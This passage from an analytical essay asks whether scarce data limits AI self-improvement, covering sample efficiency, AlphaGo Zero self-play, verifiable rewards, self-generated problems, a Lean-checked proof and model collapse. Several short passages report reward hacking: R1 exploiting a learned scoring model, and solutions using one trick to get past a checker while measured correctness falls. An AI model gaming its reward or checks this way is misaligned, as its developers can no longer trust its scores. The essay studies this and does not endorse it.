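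The main test of grammar, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and their majority vote scores 96%.

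Fitting the learning-curve formula to those two scores gives an exponent of about 0.13, which implies that reaching 90% would take over a billion words. An estimate from two points is very rough, but this one is thousands of times smaller than 32 trillion tokens, so most of a modern model's training text evidently isn't needed for basic grammar. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, found that some of the small models did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. These models scored below both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of tests of reading and inference.

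The gap is wider on harder grammar. A model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of constructions that children rarely hear. Such models barely beat guessing at forming questions, and increasing the training data to 50 million words didn't help. Wilcox (2025) concludes, more hopefully, that a human-sized dataset is enough for robust generalisations about language, though not yet by humanlike means. The scores fit both assessments, since a model can be good at common constructions and poor at rare ones.

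The allowance is also less strict than it looks, because Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, let models go through the text ten times, so a model can process a billion words. The rules don't limit computation, which is why *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats the challenge as a useful test for cases where only data is scarce. The models don't seem to learn as children do. Bazin and colleagues found no consistent advantage in training on speech addressed to children instead of Wikipedia. Adding pictures hasn't helped so far either, although few teams have tried it and the organisers' image data may be part of the reason.

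The most important result for the data argument is that the small models can't reliably learn from examples in the prompt. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test them this way, but found that 100 million words were too few for reliable in-context learning to emerge. They note that induction heads appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A model has to acquire the ability to learn a new task from four examples, and so far that has taken far more text than any child hears.

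### Does evolution count?

Humans' advantage over machines in sample efficiency shrinks if evolution counts as part of a person's training. Brains have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, and each animal's survival or death was in some sense a trial. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that much of what animals do is innate, and that their quick learning relies on brain wiring produced by evolution.

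But very little of our ancestors' experience can pass to a child. The human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, or 750 megabytes. DeepSeek-V4's training text, at about 17 bits per token, comes to some 68 terabytes before compression, around 90,000 times as much. The genome is also much too small to specify each of the brain's trillions of connections separately, so it has to hold general rules for building a brain. Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck.

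Evolution therefore resembles the search for a learning method more than pretraining. Its closest counterpart in AI is the decades researchers spent trying network designs and discarding most of them. Forethought points out that the human way of learning evolved among hunters on the savanna but also works for string theory. Our ancestors weren't selected for their ability to do string theory, so what they passed on must be quite general.

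Whether to count evolution then depends on the question. It is relevant to how hard it is to find a learner as efficient as a person, which may be very hard. But it should be left out when comparing how much data two finished learners need, and people still need far less. Premise 1 therefore remains true for the whole education. Models need perhaps ten or more times as much data as people to learn basic grammar, and the largest models take in over 100,000 times as many words as a person does, though they also learn much more.

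However, a developer can copy a trained model, whereas each person has to learn from scratch. DeepSeek-V4 was trained on about as many words as 240,000 children receive in their lifetimes. If a company runs a million copies of the model, that comes to about 24 million words per copy, fewer than a five-year-old has heard. The amount of training text can hold back self-improvement only if the text runs out or if each new generation of models has to be trained on all of it again.

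## Can a system generate its own experience?

A machine might keep learning by practising even if people cannot write new text fast enough. Premise 2 (outside supply) rules this out, because under it useful examples must come from outside the system. A program that plays the board game Go was already a counterexample in October 2017, a year after Cegłowski's talk.

### Nineteen games a second

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol learned from human games before it practised against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random weights and used no human games. It learned only by self-play, in which a system produces its own experience by competing with, or setting tasks for, copies of itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe this training as a loop of three steps.

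1. The network proposes moves. It takes in the stones on the board and produces a probability p for each possible move. It also produces a value v, which estimates who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.
2. A tree search improves on the proposals. It explores 1,600 possible continuations from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates highly, moves that have turned out well so far and moves it has rarely tried. The network judges the position at the end of each continuation. The share of the search that each move received becomes a new, usually better, probability π.
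3. Training moves the network towards the results. The weights change so as to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − sum over moves of π · log p + a small penalty on large weights

where z is 1 if the player went on to win the game and −1 if not.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search tries the first move 200 times, the second 1,200 times and the third 200 times, because the second keeps leading to good positions. Those counts give new probabilities of 12.5%, 75% and 12.5%, and training pushes the network towards them. Next time, the network proposes the second move immediately, so the search can look further ahead. No person has to label the data, because the search finds the better move and the rules of Go determine the winner.

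The search raised the fully trained network's rating from 3,055 to 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Run | Games against itself | Time | Final match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 4.9 million | About 3 days | Beat the AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, 100–0 |
| Larger network | 29 million | About 40 days | Beat AlphaGo Master, which had won 60–0 against top professionals online, 89–11 |

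Lee has probably played around 50,000 games in his life, according to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. AlphaGo Zero's smaller network played 98 times as many, but at about nineteen games a second, it played his lifetime total every 44 minutes. After 36 hours, it overtook the program that had beaten him. AlphaGo Zero therefore learned very inefficiently but very fast. Premise 1 (many examples) was true of it, but needing so many games hardly slowed it down.

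The speed came from hardware. The search took about 0.4 seconds per move, so if a game lasts roughly 200 moves, playing nineteen games a second required about 1,500 searches running at once. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) points out that DeepMind could use thousands of Google's specialised chips for its Go programs. With a hundredth of the computers, the three-day run would have taken most of a year.

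Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to imitate strong human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, and at first it also played better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to favor some that were previously unknown. It was surprisingly late to learn ladders, a simple pattern of capture that human beginners learn early. Human games gave a head start in Go, but they were not necessary, and imitating them led to weaker play in the end.

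### Chess in nine hours, Atari in two

AlphaGo Zero's method also worked for games other than Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well. After nine hours of training on chess, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. However, Go, chess and shogi each needed a separate network and millions of new games.

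AlphaZero was no more sample-efficient than its predecessor. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) put its training at 21 million games, which would take a professional playing five a day about 11,500 years. They consider needing so much data a serious obstacle in fields such as robotics and healthcare.

Their own program, EfficientZero, needs far less experience because it learns a model of its environment. AlphaZero's search could use the rules of chess to work out the position after any move, but a program playing Atari is given only the screen. EfficientZero compresses each screen into at least a few hundred numbers and learns to predict how they will change if it moves the joystick left or presses the button. Its tree search can then explore predicted futures without playing them out.

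The difficulty is learning an accurate model from little play. Earlier programs of this type learned mainly from the score and the outcome, which provide very little information per step. EfficientZero also compares its prediction of the next screen with the real one, so it gets hundreds of small corrections from every step. It predicts the total score over a stretch of time, because predicting exactly when points will be scored can be needlessly hard. In the tennis-like game *Pong*, for example, it is easy to foresee that the ball will eventually get past a motionless player, but difficult to foresee the exact moment. Finally, it re-evaluates old experience with its current, better model.

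EfficientZero reached 109% of human performance on the median game after two hours of play per game, about as long as the professional gamer practised in the comparison that included *Frostbite*. DeepMind's original Atari program had reached 96% with 500 times as much play. A program can have a high median score and still do badly on many games. Other researchers had increased the amount of play instead. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) describes programs that trained on 100 billion frames, or 52.7 years of continuous play.

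This weakens the part of Premise 2 about the physical world. A system that can build a good model from a small amount of slow experience can then practice in that model as fast as its computers allow. However, that initial experience limits how good the model can be, and a hospital is far more complex than an Atari game.

### Why Go did not settle the argument

In MIRI's December 2017 reply to Chollet, Eliezer Yudkowsky used AlphaGo Zero as evidence that a system can teach itself. Human players learn Go from other people and from a vast stock of recorded games. Even a very talented person who had to reinvent all that knowledge alone would lose to a low-ranking professional, but AlphaGo Zero reinvented it in three days. Yudkowsky asked why anyone should assume that general problem-solving is different, and added that human civilisation must also have taught itself, since "we didn't learn from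 aliens".

There was a good answer to this question in 2017. Silver and colleagues list everything that AlphaGo Zero knew about Go before it began:

- the exact rules, including which moves are legal and what the board looks like after each one
- a scoring method that gives every finished game a winner
- the shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting it changes nothing

The first two items on the list, exact rules and a scoring method, provide most of what Premise 2 assigns to the outside world. Exact rules make a perfect simulator, so a program needs only electricity to generate experience. The scoring method correctly identifies the winner, however strong the players become. Few useful skills come with either. A program that practises surgery or contract negotiation against itself has no exact rules for calculating what happens next and no formula for judging who did well.

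Human civilisation taught itself, but people had to check much of what they learned against the physical world. They found out which bridges stood and which medicines worked by trying them, and this took thousands of years. This history supports Yudkowsky's claim that no outside teacher is necessary, but it gives no reason to expect fast learning when each lesson depends on a slow experiment.

AlphaGo Zero also had not improved itself in Good's sense. Its play improved by the hour, but on the fortieth day it was still learning by the method DeepMind had written. Yudkowsky made the same distinction, describing the result as impressively fast progress that involved nothing remotely like an AI redesigning itself.

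### Rewards that a program can compute

Training language models required a substitute for the scoring rules. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often provide one by comparing a final answer with the correct answer, or by running code against a set of tests. A training signal computed this way is called a verifiable reward.

The best-known demonstration came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek took a pretrained model and applied reinforcement learning directly, without showing it any worked solutions. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. An attempt scored 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if not, with a further reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The training then compared the attempts with one another:

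advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the reasoning in the right attempts more likely and the reasoning in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem, so questions are useful only when the model solves them sometimes but not always.

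On AIME 2024, the model's score rose from 15.6% (about 5 of the 30 problems) to 77.9% (about 23). When it answered each problem 16 times and gave its most common answer, it reached 86.7%. Both final scores are well above the average human competitor's. Its answers also became much longer during training, as it learned to check its work and try other approaches without being shown how. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the middle of an argument, because the reward did not depend on whether the text was readable.

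R1-Zero's reinforcement learning did without human-written solutions, but it still relied on human-written questions and a model already trained on human text. DeepSeek lists about 26,000 questions in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, a small part of which came from programs. The starting model had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek explains that this training lets the model produce plausible attempts, from which reinforcement learning can select the good ones. A network with random weights can learn from a badly played game of Go because the game still has a winner, but on an AIME problem it would produce gibberish in all 16 attempts and learn nothing.

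### Models that set their own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed the human questions as well. In their system, one model both sets programming puzzles and solves them. Each puzzle is built around a program, an input and the output that the program produces. Take a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates. With the input [3, 1, 3], its output is [1, 3]. The model can turn this into three kinds of puzzle:

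- Given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output, find an input that would produce it. Here [1, 3] is as good an answer as [3, 1, 3].
- Given several inputs with their outputs and a short description, write the program.

A computer runs the code to establish the right answer, so a wrong answer from the model cannot count as correct. When the model sets a puzzle, its reward is the share of its attempts to solve it that fail, but it gets no reward if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. A puzzle it solves once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.875, and one it solves seven times earns 0.125. This pushes the model to invent problems it can only just solve. The only example Zhao and colleagues supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

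They measured the results on standard tests of mathematics and programming that people had written:

| Starting model | Average score before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion weights | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion weights | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

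The 7-billion-weight model scored 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Some of its competitors had trained on tens of thousands of them. The 7-billion-weight model's average mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, though it had practised only on code.

"Zero data" is still misleading. All these models had already been trained on trillions of words, and the gains varied greatly with the starting model. Llama gained less from its own puzzles than the 4.5 points it gained from a set of human-written problems. Since even random rewards had improved a Qwen model in Shao and colleagues' experiment, some of the Qwen gains here may also come from skills the models already had. Self-play clearly brought out those skills without human problems, but we can't tell from the table how much it added to them.

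*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of the same model. One copy, the Challenger, earns rewards for posing problems at the edge of what the other, the Solver, can do, and the Solver earns rewards for solving them. One model with 4 billion weights gained 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning. A larger one gained 3.81 points in general reasoning after three rounds, according to the project page.

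Unlike *Absolute Zero*, R-Zero uses problems in ordinary language, with no code to run to check answers, so it treats the Solver's most common answer as correct. This works while the Solver is usually right, but when most of its attempts contain the same mistake, training rewards that mistake.

In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained two Qwen mathematics models on answers that each model had labelled itself. In three rounds, the smaller model's average score rose from 37.1 to 40.3, and the larger model's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds added almost nothing or made the models worse, probably because errors in the labels had accumulated. AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days without this problem because the winner of a Go game can be determined exactly from the rules.

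The tasks that models invent can also lack variety. Yu and colleagues asked several models to invent 1,000 tasks each and measured how many distinct kinds there were. Without any examples, the model with the most varied output produced the equivalent of 12 kinds. When the prompts drew on a whole collection of 175 existing tasks, the figure rose to 29.1, higher than the 20 kinds in the collection itself. A small set of outside examples can apparently add a lot of variety, but without one a model tends to keep producing familiar problems.

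Several successors to R-Zero therefore use human text again. *SPADE* (2026) reports that one of them, PasoDoble, draws on pretraining text and keeps improving past the point where R-Zero levels off. Another, SPICE, bases its problems on outside documents, according to *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026). Others try to replace the missing checker. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the Challenger and the Solver. *G-Zero* (2026) attempts open-ended tasks that have no checker, but warns that a model can deteriorate if it trains on its own unfiltered output.

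Self-play for language models now needs only a few outside inputs, namely a pretrained model, a way to check answers and perhaps a few hundred examples to keep the problems varied. A developer has to obtain these only once. This is very different from Premise 2, though nobody has yet published a language self-play run that keeps improving for as long as AlphaGo Zero did.

### A proof that nobody had found

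DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1-Zero's training because it is hard to check automatically whether a proof in ordinary language is correct. This is easy in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, because each proof is written in steps so small that a program called the kernel can check that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The kernel can reliably check proofs that are far too hard for the person reading them, just as the rules of Go can score games far beyond that person's skill.

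On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function that controls how the prime numbers are distributed, dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

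Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been formally proven never to accept a false proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, also without errors.

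No human text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude cannot have copied one. This refutes a common version of the data argument, in which a system that learns from people can never get beyond what people know. Checking also let mathematicians know that the result was true before any of them could explain why. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, in its draft of 22 November, still adopts thirteen hypotheses without fully proving them.

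The proof is weaker evidence that a system can supply all its own experience. Alpöge guided Claude for months, and one number theorist said the argument drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Less guidance can be enough for other problems. Torres cites a report that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. But those models, too, had first learned mathematics from people.

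It also leaves the question of self-improvement open. *What Improves, Who Drives It* distinguishes a system that gets better at its tasks from one that gets better at producing further improvements, and the first does not guarantee the second. A proof about prime numbers doesn't give the next Claude a better way to learn. The proof could become training material, and the skill behind it may well help with AI research, but each claim would need its own evidence.

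### When the check takes a week

How far self-generated experience can replace the outside world depends mostly on how long it takes to check an attempt. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, in 650 rounds of 8,192. Each round had to wait for the one before, because the model changed in between. Suppose a developer has enough machines to check a whole round at once. The time spent waiting for results is then 650 times the length of one check:

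| Time to check one attempt | Total wait for 650 rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 second (compare two numbers) | 11 minutes |
| 10 minutes (run a large set of software tests) | 4.5 days |
| 1 day (run a small experiment) | 1.8 years |
| 1 week (run a larger experiment) | 12.5 years |

More computers do not shorten these waits. Developers can overlap the rounds or use fewer of them, and a learned model that predicts the results, like EfficientZero's, could replace some of the checks. Even so, a method that takes minutes in arithmetic could take years in chemistry. DeepSeek had this problem with software tests, which are near the top of the table. The tests took so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, and R1 was not much better at it than the company's previous model.

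For work that depends on judgement, a faster computer does not help. To reward qualities such as helpfulness, DeepSeek trained a second model to score R1's answers. With too much training on these scores, R1 learned to exploit the scoring model's weaknesses, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used the scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, and relied on people to write examples where it had no reliable reward signal.

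Yu and colleagues tested how easy such markers are to fool. They collected 150 pairs of answers in which the worse one had some superficial appeal, such as greater length, neater formatting or a more confident tone. Nine models had to choose the better answer. On average they were right 36% to 54% of the time, and most did no better than chance. With a written list of criteria, they were right 64% to 84% of the time. These pairs were deliberately misleading, and ordinary ones would be easier. But training rewards a model for answers that exploit this kind of weakness, and one error in six leaves plenty to exploit. Yu and colleagues also found that research on self-play for language models is concentrated in fields like mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers.

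The range of problems a system can check automatically can grow. R1-Zero had no automatic check for proofs, but Lean can check them once somebody has translated the problem into its language. Written criteria have brought some matters of judgement closer to being checkable. No tool of this kind can show what a drug does over ten years or whether customers will like a product, so Premise 2 still holds for those questions.

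AI research includes both fast and slow experiments. A computer can test within minutes whether a rewritten program runs faster, and often within hours whether a small network learns better from the same data. But when a full training run takes three months, a company can test whether an idea still works at that scale only about four times a year.

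## Can models learn from data that models wrote?

Most text outside games, code and formal proofs, such as a history of Portugal or a review of a coffee shop, has no answer that a program can check. Yet developers increasingly train models on text of this kind written or rewritten by other models. Such text is synthetic data, which is training data produced by a model or program rather than collected from people or the world. If synthetic data could replace human writing, Premise 2 (outside supply) would fail for pretraining as well. A theorem from information theory seems to rule out that replacement.

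### What processing cannot add

The theorem is the data processing inequality. Let X be whatever a model should learn about the world, D the data somebody collected about it, and Z the trained model. If the model learns about the world only through the data, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

where I measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another. However clever the processing, the model can't reveal more about the world than the data did. Someone with Monday's newspaper can summarise it, translate it and argue with it, but will not find Tuesday's football results in it.

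Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the inequality to a model that trains on its own output. The new model learns about the world only through the old model's text, so it can contain no more information about the world than the old model did, and in practice it usually contains less. Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia 60% of the time and Sydney 40% of the time. If it answers 1,000 times and then trains on all the answers, the best possible result is the same 60/40 split. More likely, the sample names Canberra 585 or 615 times, and the next model learns that proportion instead.

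However, the limit is what the data contain, and a model may have extracted much less. Even the Canberra model holds more information than its answers show. If it always gave its more common answer, it would get this question right every time, but it would also always be wrong on questions where its more common answer is wrong.

The inequality also ignores the computation needed to work things out. Writing down the prime factors of 8,633, which are 89 and 97, adds nothing for a learner with unlimited computing power, because the number already determines them, but any other learner has to calculate them. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that by the classical measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because the rules of chess and the training program are both short. They propose another measure, epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner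 with limited computing power can extract from data, and they show that computation can increase it. One of their examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. Shapes appear that travel across the grid, and a learner without enough computing power to simulate every cell can still learn how the shapes behave.

Synthetic data can exploit this. For example, a program can quickly multiply two primes to create a factoring exercise with a known answer. But Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee that what a model learns will help with any particular task.

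### How much a filter adds

A model can also get past the limit if something outside it affects the training. With an outside signal S, such as a checker's verdicts, the inequality becomes

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

The last term is the information about the world that the signal adds to the data. Li and colleagues call a training loop open if this term is above zero and closed if it isn't.

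Suppose a model gets 40% of problems right and writes 1,000 solutions, so that 400 are right and 600 wrong. A checker passes 95% of the right ones (380) and 5% of the wrong ones (30). Of the 410 solutions that remain, 380 are right, or about 93%. The model wrote every one of them, but each verdict supplied about 0.69 bits of information on whether a solution was right. The result depends on the checker:

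| Right solutions passed | Wrong solutions passed | Solutions kept | Share of kept solutions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 410 | 93% |
| 70% | 30% | 460 | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 500 | 40% |
| 30% | 70% | 540 | 22% |

The checker in the third row does no better than a coin toss, so the solutions it keeps are no better on average than everything the model wrote. The checker in the last row does worse than chance, and using it is worse than not checking at all. Some AI markers also fell below chance when Yu and colleagues gave them deliberately misleading answers.

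Even in the first row, the outcome depends heavily on what kind of errors the 30 accepted wrong solutions contain. Unrelated mistakes largely cancel out during training, but if all 30 solutions use the same trick to get past the checker, the model learns that trick. Pu, Gao and colleagues note in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that a system's acceptance scores can rise while its correctness, measured from outside the system, falls.

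The average of 40% can also mislead. If the model solves 400 of the problems every time and never solves the other 600, the filter mostly keeps solutions to problems the model could already solve.

A checker for ordinary writing has to be a person, a written list of criteria or another model. Li and colleagues argue that such a soft standard can work as long as it stays fixed while the model being checked changes. They also tested a standard that could shift, by training a judge model on its own earlier verdicts to work out for itself what a good answer required. The answers it judged stayed the same, but it accepted fewer of them in every round until it rejected nearly all of them. Each round's criticisms looked plausible, so nobody reading only the criticisms would have noticed the drift.

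### Copies of copies

The closed loop became famous in 2024 under the name "model collapse". In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained a second model on these continuations, a third on the second model's continuations, and so on.

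The researchers tested every generation on real articles and measured perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the text. Fine-tuning on the real articles had reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. It rose by 20 to 28 points in later generations, which trained only on model-written text. In a second version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and the models got only slightly worse.

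When models train on text that other models wrote, rare things disappear first. Suppose a word appears once in a collection of a million words. If a perfect model of that collection writes a million new words, there is a 37% chance that the rare word is missing, and a model that trains only on the new text can then never recover it. Repeating this process enough times removes all variety. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the spread of a simple bell-shaped distribution shrinks to zero over successive generations. Real networks add further errors, because they can't represent the data exactly and training doesn't find the best possible weights.

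The proof does not show that collapse comes soon. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) calculates that the time until a word disappears grows roughly in proportion to how often it appeared in the original text. The bell curve loses its spread after about as many generations as there are samples in each generation. In these simple cases, a system with millions of examples could train thousands of successors before sampling errors alone did much damage. The faster decline in the Wikipedia experiment must have had other causes as well. One may be that the researchers generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which favours common phrasing from the start.

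A more important objection is that developers don't usually throw away their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of small language models on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size. The models got steadily worse when the new stories replaced the old ones, but when the new stories were added to the old ones, the error on test stories stayed level or fell.

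The second version also gave each model more text, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a control in which the collection grew just as fast but contained only the latest model's stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so the original stories were what prevented the decline. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those stories. Apparently, the fixed collection that keeps a series of models stable doesn't have to come from people, as long as the models in the series didn't write it.

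The same team worked out why in a simplified mathematical model, where each generation fits a straight-line relationship to data with random noise. Every generation adds some error. If the data are replaced, each contribution is as large as the first. If everything is kept, the i-th contribution is only 1/i² as large, because the new data make up a shrinking share of the total. For a growing but purely synthetic collection it is 1/i. With the first generation's error set at 1, the totals are:

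| Generations | Replace the data | Growing, all synthetic | Keep everything (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Without end | No limit | No limit | 1.64 |

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, reach a similar result with a different statistical model. Collapse is unavoidable when training on synthetic data alone, but training on a mixture of real and synthetic data can avoid it if the amount of synthetic data stays below a certain limit.

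Keeping the old data worked better for some models than for others. Models that generated the shapes of drug molecules stayed about as good as before, but models that generated pictures of faces still got slowly worse and stopped producing details such as glasses. These experiments refute the claim that synthetic data must ruin a model. But self-improvement requires models to get better, and the experiments give little reason to think that synthetic data helps with that.

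### Rewriting the web

There is evidence from pretraining that model-written data can help. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta trained more than 1,000 language models, with up to 3 billion weights, on different mixtures of text (*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, 2025). Some of the text came straight from the web. A model with 7 billion weights wrote the rest. It rewrote web pages as clear prose or as questions and answers, and wrote new textbook chapters on topics taken from the web.

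| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | No faster |
| One-third rewritten pages, two-thirds web | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large amounts of data |
| Textbooks only | Notably worse |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web | Worse |

Every mixture of web and synthetic text did better than its synthetic text alone. With enough data, the mixtures that were one-third synthetic also beat web text alone, which is hard to explain if synthetic text is only a worse copy of the original. Forethought notes that purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture that includes some human writing. A larger model did not necessarily write better training text than one with about 8 billion weights, so the benefit doesn't seem to come mainly from the knowledge of the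 model that writes the text.

The five- to tenfold speed-up probably overstates how much synthetic text helps, because Kang and colleagues compared their mixtures with unfiltered web text, which leaves a rewriting model a lot of low-quality text to clean up. Synthetic text also appeared to help less with larger models than with larger amounts of data. Faster training doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of human text needed, since every rewritten page needs an original.

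Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, directly measured how much real text model-written rewrites can save. They limited real web text to 200 million tokens (about 164,000 documents) but did not limit computation. One model rewrote each document up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. A separate small model trained on the originals and the rewrites predicted unseen web text as well as one trained on an estimated 1.48 times as much real text. The gain had almost stopped growing by the 32nd rewrite.

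Two further methods kept more of the connection between a document and its rewrites. The first joined all 32 versions into one long document with the original at the end, which raised the figure to 1.64. The original usually contains more detail than a rewrite, so predicting the original from the rewrites is harder than the reverse. Kim and colleagues suspect that this is why the order helped. In the second method, at 32 points in the original, the other model inserted a short explanation of how the text that comes next follows from what came before. This raised the figure to 1.80, so 200 million real tokens were as useful as about 360 million would otherwise have been.

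These savings take a lot of computation. Thirty-two rewrites of every document come to about 3.7 billion tokens, or nearly 40 synthetic tokens for each real token saved. With the inserted explanations, the ratio falls to about 14. This could be worthwhile for a company with plenty of computers and little text, but it is a single 1.8-fold gain, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the next generation would get another.

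The rewriting model, Llama 3.1 8B, had itself been trained on trillions of tokens, so some of the apparent saving in data may come from that earlier training. Kim and colleagues respond to this objection that a student model five times larger, and so closer to the rewriter's level, gained more from the same synthetic text, not less. They also cite an experiment in which the Llama model improved at a factual task by training on its own rewrites. Neither result completely rules out the objection.

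Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, avoided the problem by using no outside writer at all. Their method has three steps:

1. Find pairs of related documents in the training text, such as a research paper and a program that implements it.
2. Take a model pretrained on that text and train it further to write the second document of a pair when given the first.
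3. Have it write new documents from originals throughout the collection, then train a new model on the originals and the new documents together.

The model used a real post comparing coffee houses in San Diego to write an essay on espresso machines in one case and a piece praising one café in another. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so it misses much of the connection between related documents. The second step captures some of this connection, and the new documents pass it on.

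A model trained on 10 billion tokens of real text, repeated 20 times, answered 47.7% of test questions correctly on average. Replacing some of the repetition with 75 billion synthetic tokens raised this to 50.0%. A model trained on 20 times as much distinct real text reached 53.2%, so the synthetic text provided 42% of the gain from the extra real text. In a run with 50 billion real tokens, it provided 48%, though the comparison model there had only about ten times as much real text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same method, reports that synthetic text provided 60% of the gain in its best result.

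The models improved even though their training text became less accurate. Automatic fact-checking found errors in 15.1% of the synthetic documents in the smaller run and 8.7% in the larger, compared with 1.8% of the real ones. One round of training on synthetic text evidently does more good than harm at these error rates. But like Kang and colleagues, Yang's team tested only one round, and a later generation of models trained on these documents would start with their mistakes. Large-scale evidence on five or ten rounds would be far more relevant to self-improvement.

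### How much contact with the outside is enough?

These results also bear on a stronger version of the information-theory objection, which says that synthetic data make an intelligence explosion impossible. Take any average property of a model's text, such as the share of restaurant reviews that are favourable. Let m be its current value, m* its true value in the world, α (alpha) the share of fresh real data in each round of training, and e a random error. Then

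next m = (1 − α) × m + α × m* + e

If the typical error is one percentage point per round and there are no real data, m will typically have drifted 10 points from the truth after 100 rounds. If 10% of the data are real, each round pulls m back a little and the drift levels off at about 2.3 points. The objection assumes that a system improving itself without people must let α shrink towards zero. In that case, its picture of the world would decay, and its rapid improvement would turn into decline.

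The mathematics is sound, but the assumption is wrong, because a system can work without people and still keep its original training text, run programs and carry out experiments. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments, the language models did not collapse even though the share of original stories fell with every generation. The equation also leaves out test results, and a single result can carry as much information as the checker's verdict did.

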